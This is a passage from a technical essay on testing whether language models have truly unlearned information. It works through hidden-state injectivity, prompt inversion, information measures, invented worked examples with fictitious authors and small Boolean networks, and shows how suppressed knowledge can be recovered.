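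They then read some of the closest pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, these were nearly identical pieces of Python code, and most differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. One such pair in Llama was 1.274 apart at the last layer. The paper also gives 1.274 as this model's minimum distance in another experiment. That doesn't match the 0.620 above, but both are far above the threshold.

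Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Whether it makes prompts collide depends on what is quantised. When Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, no prompts collided, and the smallest distances between states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead. With 8 bits there were no collisions, but with 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Four bits allow only about 16 values for each number. Von Strauss spaced these evenly over a range set by the largest number in the layer, so a few extreme values can make the steps very coarse for all the others.

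The rounding caused these collisions. Von Strauss proves that hidden states stay distinct if a distortion moves each of them by less than half the smallest distance between any two. The 4-bit rounding exceeded this limit in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared.

### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own hidden state, it should be possible to recover the prompt from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this using the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries first tokens until one reproduces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and tries second tokens, and so on to the end. For a prompt of n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most n × V trials, while guessing whole prompts could take Vⁿ. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

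On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, ten of which were random strings. It averaged 28 seconds per 20-token prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 other prompts and also recovered them all exactly. Their own variant, which settles on a token only at the end of each search, reached 97.5 per cent. Its failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

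Recovering the prompt is much harder from the last hidden state alone, although the theorem guarantees that this vector identifies it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing so to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct the input from this vector, with training limited to about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts and only 5.3 per cent in 512-token texts. For a smaller transformer that Badger trained from scratch, the decoder recovered 5.0 per cent of the tokens in 512-token texts after the transformer was trained and 4.7 per cent before.

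Badger attributes this to the training objective. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in an accessible form.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Badger separates two senses of "invertible". The weaker sense requires only that each input in a finite collection has its own output, while the stronger requires that someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computation. Badger accepts that practically all language models are invertible in the weaker sense. An audit depends on the stronger one, because information that nobody can feasibly extract is of little use to an attacker.

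### Why the test needs a tolerance

Every model that the theorem covers would fail an input-set test that required exactly identical hidden states, including the retrained reference and a model with random weights. Testing the outputs instead doesn't help, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to next-token probabilities, which also differ between any two prompts with probability one.

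The test therefore has to use sets of prompts whose states are nearly identical, and the experiments give some idea of how large the tolerance must be. The nearest neighbours of a prompt tend to be copies of it with different line breaks, so a very small tolerance shows only which formatting differences the model nearly ignores. Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured how far each prompt's last-layer hidden state was from its nearest neighbour. For 99 per cent of the prompts, the distance was more than about a fifth of the average length of a hidden state. A tolerance of 0.1 on that scale, InversionView's usual value, would leave almost every prompt in the sample alone in its set.

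InversionView avoids much of this problem by reading single components, such as the output of one attention head, which may carry far less information than the whole hidden state. An auditor could also write prompts that differ only in the target attribute, so that wording and layout contribute less to the distance.

### Information about a prompt and knowledge about the world

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something in a hidden state, the information is still there. This is true of the prompt's text, but applying it to what the model knows would be a serious mistake.

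The historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. A prompt that names him has its own hidden state, even in a model that was never trained on the name. Someone with unlimited computing power and a complete list of birthplaces could work back from the hidden state to the prompt, find the name and look up the birthplace. The mutual information between hidden state and birthplace is therefore always as high as it can be, whether before training, after training or after perfect unlearning. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal doesn't have this problem, because it concerns what can be learned about the answer from the weights.

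In this example, the list supplies all the knowledge. A useful measure must therefore limit what the reader can contribute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by choosing a family 𝒱 of permitted readers, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that a representation R holds about Y is

I_𝒱(R → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | R),

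where H_𝒱(Y) is the uncertainty that the best reader in the family has about Y without seeing R, and H_𝒱(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the family includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. As *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, two representations are then equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss. Under the theorem, this makes the hidden states of a trained model and those of a random one equally useful.

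When a reader is limited, computation can create usable information. A model that has learned birthplaces can turn the name "Wattenbach" into a vector from which a simple reader extracts the birthplace, "Rantzau". A model that hasn't learned them gives the reader little more than the name. An auditor wants to detect the usable information that the model adds.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how badly an unlimited reader can mislead. To test whether a model follows a given algorithm, they looked for a reversible map from its hidden states to the algorithm's variables. They swapped one variable's value between two prompts, mapped the result back and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicts. One of their tasks was the one that InversionView studied in GPT-2 small, where the model has to continue a sentence about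 Mary and John with the right name. With sufficiently complex maps, agreement on this task was 100 per cent even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect match is always possible under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is injectivity. They also found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the map could be, which again suggests that learning shows up in how easily information can be read.

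The input-set test uses nearness as a very simple reader. If people from Rantzau cluster together although their names have nothing in common, the auditor's list of birthplaces can't have caused the clustering, because the distances were computed without it.

### Does distance reflect what the model can use?

Mutual information leaves out geometry altogether, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) observes, and distance at least puts it back. But prompts can be far apart for reasons that hardly affect the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues built sets of prompts that lead to the same next token. Some ended with the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after 50 tokens of unrelated text. Others asked for the same translation or the same sum but used different separators, such as a colon and an arrow. The smallest distances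 in Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 mixed texts | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Same unfinished sentence | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Same translation | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
| Same sum | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the mixed texts form many more pairs, which makes a small minimum more likely. Still, any two of the fox prompts are more than six units apart at the last layer, even though the model continues both with "dog". The model uses the last-layer state only to score the next token, so most of this distance does not affect its first choice.

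Prompts can also be close at one site while the model still distinguishes them clearly at another. The two mixed texts that were only 0.001 apart at the first layer must have been at least 0.620 apart at the last, because no pair was closer than that there. Later layers may have amplified the small difference, or attention may have brought in a larger one from earlier positions. An auditor who looked only at the last token in the first layer could have wrongly concluded that the model did not distinguish the two texts.

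Part of the growth in distance is due to scale. Von Strauss found that hidden states get longer with depth and that the distances between them, divided by their average length, stay roughly stable across layers. The layers rescale their inputs, so relative distance is the better measure. In the small GPT-2 model, relative distance also stayed about the same throughout training. An auditor therefore can't tell much about what a model has learned from the general spacing between prompts, and has to look at which prompts are neighbours.

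## An unlearning test built from input sets, worked on fictitious authors

No published paper sets out the input-set test as a complete procedure, but its parts exist. The sets of inputs with near-identical representations come from Huang and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues developed a way to compare two models by the inputs each represents almost identically. The idea of testing a model on fictitious people comes from Maini and colleagues. Together these parts make a test that one can work through by hand on eight invented authors. The hidden states and scores in the example are also invented, not measured on a real model.

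### Eight authors from two cities

Abel, Dunne, Egan and Holt come from Quito, and Brandt, Corso, Frost and Grady come from Tallinn. The cities were assigned by lot, so the names give no hint of them. TOFU's fictitious authors would be less suitable, because Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 make up each name to fit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. A model never trained on the biographies could sometimes predict the region from the name.

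A developer fine-tunes a language model on biographies of all eight authors and later wants it to forget where they were born. The city is therefore the target attribute. An auditor gives the model eight prompts of the form "The novelist Abel was born in the city of" and reads the hidden state at the last token, in a layer where the model has already retrieved the city. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that this hidden state has only three numbers:

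h = (3, c, p)

The 3 is common to all eight prompts. The number c is +1 for Quito and −1 for Tallinn, and p is between −0.1 and 0.1 and differs from author to author. The auditor measures distance as D = ‖h − h′‖ / ‖h‖ and sets ε to 0.1.

Two authors from the same city differ only in p, by at most 0.2. Their vectors are about 3.16 long, so D is at most 0.2 / 3.16 ≈ 0.06, which is within the tolerance. Authors from different cities differ by 2 in c, so D is at least 2 / 3.16 ≈ 0.63. Each near-identical set therefore contains the authors from one city.

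The information that an author's set S gives about the city Y is

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H is the entropy, −Σ q log₂ q over the probabilities q of the possible cities. It measures uncertainty in bits. Half the authors come from each city, so H(Y) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Within each set all the authors come from the same city, so no uncertainty remains, and the sets give 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

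Suppose the developer now trains only the layers after this site, until the model answers "I don't know". The hidden states at the site stay the same, so the sets do too, and they still give 1 bit. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for any model, one can build another with exactly the same outputs whose hidden layer also contains every feature of the original model, connected to the output by zero weights. In an image classifier, deleting the output unit for a class reduces accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. A model that has kept everything can therefore match any score computed from outputs alone.

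Suppose instead that the developer finds a method that removes the birthplaces, so c is 0 for every author. Every vector is at least 3 long, and any two now differ by at most 0.2, so D is at most 0.07 and all eight authors fall into one set. Four come from each city, as in the whole group, so the uncertainty about birthplace is still 1 bit and the set gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information.

| Model | Answer about Abel | Near-identical sets | H(Y \| S) | I(S; Y) |
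|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quito | One set per city | 0 | 1 bit |
| After suppression | "I don't know" | One set per city | 0 | 1 bit |
| After removal | A guess | One set with all eight | 1 | 0 bits |

Real results would usually lie in between. If each of two sets contained three authors from one city and one from the other, the remaining uncertainty would be −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits, so the sets would give 0.19 bits.

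Fano's inequality converts a result in bits, which is hard to judge by itself, into a limit on how often a guess can be correct. Xu and Strohmer (2025) use it in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* to bound how well anyone could infer a hidden attribute from what a model releases. With two equally common cities, someone who knows only an author's set can guess the city correctly at most 75 per cent of the time if the result is 0.19 bits, and at most about 56 per cent even if it is only 0.01 bits.

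### Two reasons why a model merges inputs

In the original model, Abel and Dunne share a set because the model has learned that both come from Quito. Their closeness is evidence of learned information, as it was when GPT-2 XL merged names connected to the Philippines. After removal, Abel and Brandt share a set because nothing at the site separates them, so their closeness is evidence that such information is missing.

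The number of merged pairs does not show whether the site still carries birthplace. Suppose that Abel, Dunne, Brandt and Corso write crime novels and the other four write poetry, and that after removal the site carries genre instead of city. There are again two sets of four, and the model still merges 12 of the 28 possible pairs. But each set now contains two authors from each city, so an author's set gives 0 bits of information about birthplace. The test must therefore measure whether an author's set predicts the target attribute.

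It also has to exclude whatever the text of the prompt already reveals. Suppose the names had not been neutral, and three of the Quito authors but only one of the Tallinn authors had Spanish names. A model that had never read the biographies might group the Spanish names together, and its sets would give 0.19 bits about the city. To correct for this, let B be what the name reveals and compute

I(S; Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, S).

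The name leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A model that sorts the authors by city removes all of it and scores 0.81, while one that sorts them by the sound of their names removes none and scores 0. *Conditional probing* calculates the same difference but measures uncertainty for a limited family of probes.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, goes a step further and places every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The adjusted score is

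(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg uses explained variance, but the same formula also works in bits. For the Spanish names, the floor is 0.19 bits and the ceiling is 1 bit, so sorting by city scores 1 and sorting by name scores 0. The ceiling has to come from the auditor's own list of birthplaces, because no reader can work out a birthplace from a neutral name alone.

Garg applied this correction to four influential studies by measuring their claims against a floor computed from the text. The studies had reported that language models internally represent where places are, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true and a user's demographic group. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

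In another experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate and then changed the kind of data they received. The probe score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about that quantity, while the adjusted score went from 0.78 to 0.82. An auditor who compares forgotten authors with retained ones could similarly mistake a difference in the data for forgetting if one group's names reveal more about them.

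### The protocol

The full test has six steps:

1. Write matched prompts that differ only in the name. Balance the two cities for genre, length of name and anything else that might affect the hidden state. Include authors whose birthplaces the model should keep, because a test that cannot find their cities is too weak to find the forgotten ones.
2. Choose sites where the original model's sets carry the city, then examine those sites and every other layer in the unlearned model.
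3. Fix D and ε on the original model, before looking at the unlearned one, and report how the result changes over a range of ε.
4. Build the sets. For a fixed list of authors, this only takes the distance between every pair. To find members that nobody thought of, train a decoder on the audited model's hidden states and run each text it suggests through that model.
5. Compute the score, and compare it with the scores for shuffled city labels, for the original model and for several retrained references.
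6. Search for pairs of authors that the references merge and the unlearned model separates.

The third step differs from the practice of Huang and colleagues, who choose ε after looking at the distances. Doing so is reasonable for forming a hypothesis, but it would let an auditor reach almost any verdict. With ε at 0.7, the original model's sets also merge all eight authors and give 0 bits. With ε close to zero, every author is alone in a set, so the set identifies the author and the score is 1 bit even after perfect removal.

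Shuffling the labels reveals the second error, because authors who are alone in their sets score 1 bit whatever cities they receive. It also shows how much information can appear by chance. There are 70 ways to give the label "Quito" to four of the eight authors. If the model has two sets of four, 2 of these ways give 1 bit, 32 give 0.19 bits and 36 give none. The average is 0.11 bits, although the labels are meaningless. A score of 0.19 or more occurs almost half the time, and a perfect sort about 3 per cent of the time. A real audit needs more authors, because with twenty in two sets of ten, the chance of a perfect sort falls to 1 in 92,378.

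The retrained references provide the target score. "Zero is the wrong target", as Bhattacharjee and colleagues put it, because a probe can often pick out a forgotten class of images even in a network that never trained on it, since the class resembles others that the network did learn. They therefore train a few networks without the forgotten data, each with a different random seed, and measure how far the unlearned network's probe score is from these networks' average at each layer. A score far above theirs suggests that the method has hidden the data. A score far below theirs means that the method has erased more than retraining would, which can also reveal the deletion.

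For the fictitious authors, the reference models might group some Spanish names together, and the unlearned model should do so to about the same extent. Variation between retrained models need not hide the unlearned model's differences from them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that models unlearned with current methods differ internally from retrained models by more than independently retrained models differ from each other.

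Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a good reason to examine every layer. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier, a hidden trigger that makes it give an answer chosen by an attacker. When only a tenth of the poisoned images were known, editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent, but probes still found the trigger in earlier layers, and the attack returned after one to ten training steps. Retraining on the remaining data was no better as a standard here, because that data still contained the other poisoned images and the attack still worked 76 to 100 per cent of the time.

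For the last step, Nanda and colleagues supply the search. Given an input x, they look for an x′ that makes

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

as small as possible, so that m₁ represents the two almost identically and m₂ represents them very differently. In an audit, m₁ is a retrained reference and m₂ the unlearned model. Nanda and colleagues adjust the pixels of an image, but with a list of authors the auditor can go through all the pairs. If the reference merges Abel and Brandt while the unlearned model puts them far apart, the unlearned model holds a distinction that the reference lacks.

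But a single pair of this kind is weak evidence, because two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights also disagreed strongly on the inputs this search found. The auditor should look for pairs that all the references merge, and check whether the unlearned model separates them by city of birth. Of the 28 pairs of authors, 16 combine a Quito author with a Tallinn author. If the unlearned model separates mainly those 16, the birthplaces are the likely reason.

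### What follows when inputs merge

The model's output for an input x is g(h(x)), where h computes everything up to the site and g computes the rest. If h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)), whatever g does. So if h is exactly the same for the prompts about Abel and Brandt, the later layers cannot produce "Quito" for one and "Tallinn" for the other, and no jailbreak that acts only after the site can change this.

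This holds only if h includes everything that later layers can read, and the output of one attention head is only a small part of that. Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, information about the name can bypass the head. Later positions can also attend directly to the token "Abel". A later feed-forward step may then retrieve Quito, even though the head's output was the same for both authors. The auditor would have to compare the hidden states at all positions in a layer to rule out every such route.

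The argument also requires different prompts to have exactly the same representation, which almost never happens in a standard language model. It therefore describes an ideal case, and a real audit has to rely on sets of prompts with nearly identical representations.

The conclusion covers only the prompts the auditor tried, so the model may still connect Quito with Abel's full name or a pseudonym. It also covers only the present weights. An early layer might still compute c, with a later layer multiplying it by zero just before the site. A little more training could change that zero, and the sets would sort by city again.

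A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. The auditor derives an author's set from the hidden state, so the set can carry less information about the city than the hidden state does, but never more. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Xu and Strohmer use to show that no processing of a model's output can make it reveal more about a hidden attribute. A score of 0 bits may therefore be a false pass, but 1 bit is good evidence that the information is present at the site, once the auditor has ruled out chance and hints in the text.

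### How tolerance can hide a difference

Suppose an unlearning method shrinks c from ±1 to ±0.05 instead of setting it to zero. Authors from different cities now differ by 0.1 in c and by at most 0.2 in p. The total difference is at most √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22, so D is at most 0.22 / 3 ≈ 0.07. All eight authors fall into one set and the test gives 0 bits, as it did after true removal. But a later layer that multiplies c by 20 would restore the original values.

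How much a tolerance guarantees depends on how strongly later layers can amplify small differences. A function g has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖g(h) − g(h′)‖ ≤ K · ‖h − h′‖

for all h and h′. If two hidden states are within a distance ε of each other, the model's output scores for them can then differ by at most Kε. (Here ε is the plain distance, not divided by the length of h.) *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) notes that K is typically larger for earlier layers, because a change there passes through more of the network. The same tolerance therefore guarantees less at an early site than at a late one.

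For realistic models the known bounds are almost useless. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited K during training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and K below 10 reached 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text, against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Keeping the change in output below 0.1 would then require an ε of less than 10⁻²⁶⁵, far smaller than any difference a 16-bit number can represent.

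This bound is very pessimistic because it combines the worst cases of all the model's components. On a batch of 393,000 tokens of real text, the largest number inside the model was only 160, far below the worst case. Finding the exact value of K is computationally hard, so an auditor can't simply replace the bound with the true figure.

Strong amplification is still possible in principle. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a construction in which a feed-forward step clips every component of a vector to ±δ and layer normalisation then rescales them all to ±1, however small δ is. The amplification is unlimited only if layer normalisation omits the small constant that real models usually add to its denominator. The feed-forward step that sharpened the count in Huang and colleagues' letter-counting model is a milder example of amplification.

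A more practical approach is to measure the amplification on the prompts themselves. The auditor can compare the hidden states for Abel and Brandt in the later layers to see whether they separate again. The auditor can also replace Abel's hidden state with Brandt's and check whether anything later changes, which would show whether the model uses the small difference that remains. Neither check rules out amplification on prompts that the auditor hasn't tried.

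### Indistinguishable models and indistinguishable outputs

The input-set test checks whether a model fails to distinguish certain inputs. Other definitions of unlearning depend on whether an observer can distinguish models or outputs, so a model can meet one criterion and fail the other.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines "computational unlearning" through a game modelled on cryptography. An adversary chooses the training data and the forget set. A challenger then produces an unlearned model and a retrained one and presents them in random order. The adversary, who also has the original model and knows both procedures, must identify the unlearned model. A method passes if no efficient adversary can do better than chance by more than a negligible margin. The adversary receives the weights of both models in the white-box version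 and can only query them in the black-box version.

Brimhall and colleagues tested four published methods on an image classifier, and the adversary won more than 60 per cent of the time at every size of forget set. When the methods had to forget an entire class of images, the adversary always won. The unlearned models were recognisable partly because their outputs stayed much closer to the original model's than a retrained model's did.

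They also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass if training involves chance. The adversary can run the method on the original model and check which of the two candidates matches the result exactly, which a retrained model almost never will. A method could therefore remove every trace of the eight birthplaces and still fail just because the adversary can repeat its steps.

The game is thus stricter than the input-set test in one respect. An adversary with access to the weights could run the input-set test on both models and compare the scores, so if a method passes the white-box version of the game, the test cannot reliably distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one.

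Simple models can meet even this standard. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, so deleting one gives exactly the model that retraining without it would. Bhattacharjee and colleagues got the same result, up to rounding error, for 2,400 deletion requests to classifiers whose weights are calculated from exact formulas instead of learned gradually. The version built entirely on hand-designed features was only 49 per cent accurate on a standard set of small images.

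Xu and Strohmer propose "marginal unlearning", which needs no retrained model. Suppose people ask where various authors were born, and their questions concern either only retained authors or also the eight forgotten ones. An observer who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and sees only an answer, should not be able to tell which case it came from. Formally, the observer's odds between the two cases must stay between e^−κ and e^κ for a small κ. They prove that the unlearned model's outputs are then close to a retrained model's if both models predict well on the retain data and the retrained model's outputs barely differ between the two cases.

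A model that answers "I don't know" only about the forgotten authors would fail this test, because its refusals distinguish them from the retained authors. A model that named wrong cities for the forgotten authors, in the same proportions as it names cities for the retained ones, could pass, though it might still be possible to group all eight authors by birthplace using its hidden states.

Xu and Strohmer also define "feature unlearning", which requires a model's output to carry no information about a chosen attribute. Their framework allows the same requirement for intermediate representations. If the attribute is the city and the representation is a hidden state, this requirement is close to what the input-set test measures. But, as with Wattenbach's birthplace, the exact mutual information between the hidden state and the city stays at its maximum, here 1 bit, even after perfect removal.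 The input-set test avoids this problem by measuring the information in the near-identical set instead of the hidden state.

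## Boolean networks small enough to check every input

The hidden states of the eight authors were invented to suit the argument. A network that evaluates a short logical formula allows a stricter check, because an auditor can list all its inputs and read from its weights what information it contains. The auditor can then compare the test's result with the correct answer.

### Three ways to forget a clause

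Take the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each bracketed part is a clause. A network with two hidden units computes the formula exactly:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, h₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula is true whenever y is above zero.

The hidden state is the pair (h₁, h₂). Three of the four settings of x₁ and x₂ give h₁ = 0, and three of the four settings of x₃ and x₄ give h₂ = 0, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 inputs produce the state (0, 0). Three inputs produce (1, 0), three produce (0, 1) and one produces (1, 1). The inputs in each of these identical sets share exactly the same state, so the test needs no tolerance here. This does not contradict the proof that prompts almost never share a state, because that proof does not cover ReLU networks.

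A developer now wants the network to forget the clause x₁ AND x₂, so the target attribute is whether an input satisfies this clause. Four of the 16 inputs do, so the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, as it was for authors split three to one between the cities. In the original network, an input's set determines whether it satisfies the clause, so the test gives the full 0.81 bits.

One edit sets the output weight of h₁ to zero, which leaves y = h₂. The output no longer depends on the clause, but the hidden states are unchanged. The test still gives 0.81 bits, which correctly indicates suppression.

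Another edit sets the input weights of h₁ to zero. Then h₁ = ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, and only two sets remain, with 12 and 4 members. A quarter of the inputs in each set satisfy the clause, as in the whole group, so the test gives 0 bits. That verdict is correct, because the edited unit no longer shows which variables the clause joined. (Someone who knew that the formula uses all four variables could still guess.)

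The developer could also lower the bias of h₁ from −1 to −3. Since x₁ + x₂ is never more than 2, h₁ is again 0 for every input, so the sets have 12 and 4 members and the test gives 0 bits, as before. This is a false pass, because the unit still has weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂. Anyone who inspects the network can read the clause from those weights, and changing the bias back to −1 restores it.

| Edit | Sizes of the identical sets | Score | Can one read the clause from the weights? |
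|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 0.81 bits | Yes |
| Output weight set to 0 | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 0.81 bits | Yes |
| Input weights set to 0 | 12, 4 | 0 bits | No |
| Bias lowered to −3 | 12, 4 | 0 bits | Yes |

Zeroing the input weights and lowering the bias produce networks with the same hidden state and output on all 16 inputs, so no probe of that layer can distinguish them. Input sets at this layer therefore cannot show whether a computation was removed or only blocked. A tighter tolerance or a better sample of inputs would not prevent the false pass.

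Reading the unit before the ReLU step would help here, because with the lowered bias the sum x₁ + x₂ − 3 is −1 for inputs that satisfy the clause and −2 or −3 for the rest, while with zeroed input weights it is always −1. But a developer can block the computation earlier. If every input first passes through a multiplier, normally 1, the developer can set the multipliers for x₁ and x₂ to 0. Nothing computed after that point then depends on x₁ or x₂, so the test gives 0 bits at every later site, even though the input weights of h₁ still encode the clause.

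A relearning attack might also fail to recover the clause. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would affect the error. When a unit's sum is below zero on every input, small changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) makes this point about trained ReLU networks. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal through h₁, whether the developer zeroed its input weights or lowered its bias, though an attacker who edits the bias by hand restores the clause at once.

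### Unlearning in trained logical networks

Networks that learn a formula from examples are less tidy. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) trained a network with 16 hidden units on a formula of eight two-variable clauses. One unit per clause would have been enough, but training spread each clause over several. The clause x₃ AND x₁₁ had positive weights on six units, one of which also responded to three other clauses. Two clauses may share a few units without being confused, because only a clause's own pair of variables activates all of its units. Some other units lower the output when only one variable of a pair is present.

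The weights of such a network still reveal its formula. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each variable with the one whose weights were most strongly correlated with its own. If the network had been trained on enough data to learn the formula well, this pairing almost always recovered every clause.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks of this kind to study unlearning, with each clause standing for one concept. Their 13 set-ups had four to eight clauses of four to eight variables, and the network had to forget one or two of them. They compared three techniques:

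- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the target clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

They tuned each technique so that the network recognised no examples of the target clause and as many examples of the other clauses as possible. They then trained each network for up to 60 more steps and counted how many it took to recognise 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfy the forgotten clause. The table gives the medians for formulas whose clauses share no variables. The change in weights is a cosine distance, so 0 means the weight vectors point in the same direction and 1 means they are perpendicular.

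| Technique | Change in weights | Steps, training on the target clause | Steps, training on all clauses | Steps, training on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method barely changed the weights, and the network often relearned the clause without a single example of it. It did so even more readily when clauses shared variables. In that case, after the task-vector method, training on the other clauses always restored the clause, in a median of six steps.

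For distillation, distance from the old weights is weaker evidence of removal. A new network may assign its units to clauses in a different order, so its weights would be far from the old ones even if it had learned the target clause perfectly. Better evidence is that training on the other clauses never brought the target clause back. Kodama and colleagues do not report how fast a network that never encountered the clause would learn it, but the distilled network, which took 17 steps, is a reasonable substitute. After gradient ascent, the clause returned in less than half that time.

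The measure of recovery also counts only inputs that satisfy the clause, so a network that answered "true" to every input would score 100 per cent. The distilled networks did not drift towards answering "true" to everything under the same training, which is reassuring but doesn't establish whether the other networks did.

Kodama and colleagues also tested whether further training reverses the weight changes made by unlearning. For each unit and clause, they measured the share of the new weight change that lay along the same line as the unlearning change. After the task-vector method, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 for random changes to four to eight weights. They conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding. However, the high share may simply reflect the training examples. All of a clause's variables are 1 in every example that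 satisfies it, so training on these examples changes all the clause's weights into a given unit by about the same amount. Unlearning and relearning would then follow the same line even in a network that retained nothing of the original encoding. The share also doesn't show whether the new change reverses the unlearning change or extends it.

### A signal below the threshold

Samanta and colleagues used a stricter test of recovery, which requires the network to distinguish inputs that contain a feature from inputs that don't. Their networks compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, which forces many features to share directions in the hidden state. Each feature is present one time in ten, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction would delete A as well, so they instead trained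 the output for B towards zero and kept the first layer fixed.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. In 100 networks, the average after suppression was 0.505, and restoring only the bias of B's output to its earlier value raised it to 0.815. This is the trained counterpart of lowering and then restoring the bias of h₁. The recovery was partial. With a threshold that allowed about 1 per cent false alarms, the network detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs with B.

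Another repair replaced B's suppressed score with its absolute value. This raised the output for B, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the network responded most strongly to inputs that contained A but not B. A larger output therefore does not prove that knowledge has returned.

These networks give some inputs the same hidden state even without unlearning. A and B point in opposite directions, so an input with A at strength 0.3 has the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features are equal. An auditor who happened to compare those two inputs would conclude that the network can't detect B, although it usually can.

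Restoring the bias stopped working when Samanta and colleagues let the first layer change during suppression. In 30 such networks, the length of the vector that B adds to the hidden state fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and the AUROC after restoring the bias was 0.501. A linear probe reached 0.511, while a more flexible probe built from decision trees reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise of about a tenth of the hidden state's usual size lowered the decision-tree probe's AUROC to 0.502. A near-identical set with a tolerance of about that size would hide the remaining signal, much as it would hide authors' birthplaces if they made only a tiny difference to the representation.

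Most of the shrinking came from the other features. When the researchers trained only the 15 other outputs, B's vector still shrank to 0.0025, but it kept its full length if B never appeared in the inputs. B disturbs the other outputs without helping to predict them. If v is the vector that B adds, the disturbance raises their average squared error by

(σ² / n) · vᵀHv,

where σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and the matrix H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training on those outputs shrinks v in every direction to which they respond. The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed.

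Training on what the network should keep weakened the target here, but often brought it back in the logical networks. The effect evidently depends on how the target and the material to be kept share the network. Hazardous biology is not independent of ordinary biology, and a model may well need part of the hazardous material to predict the ordinary.

### How far the small cases carry over

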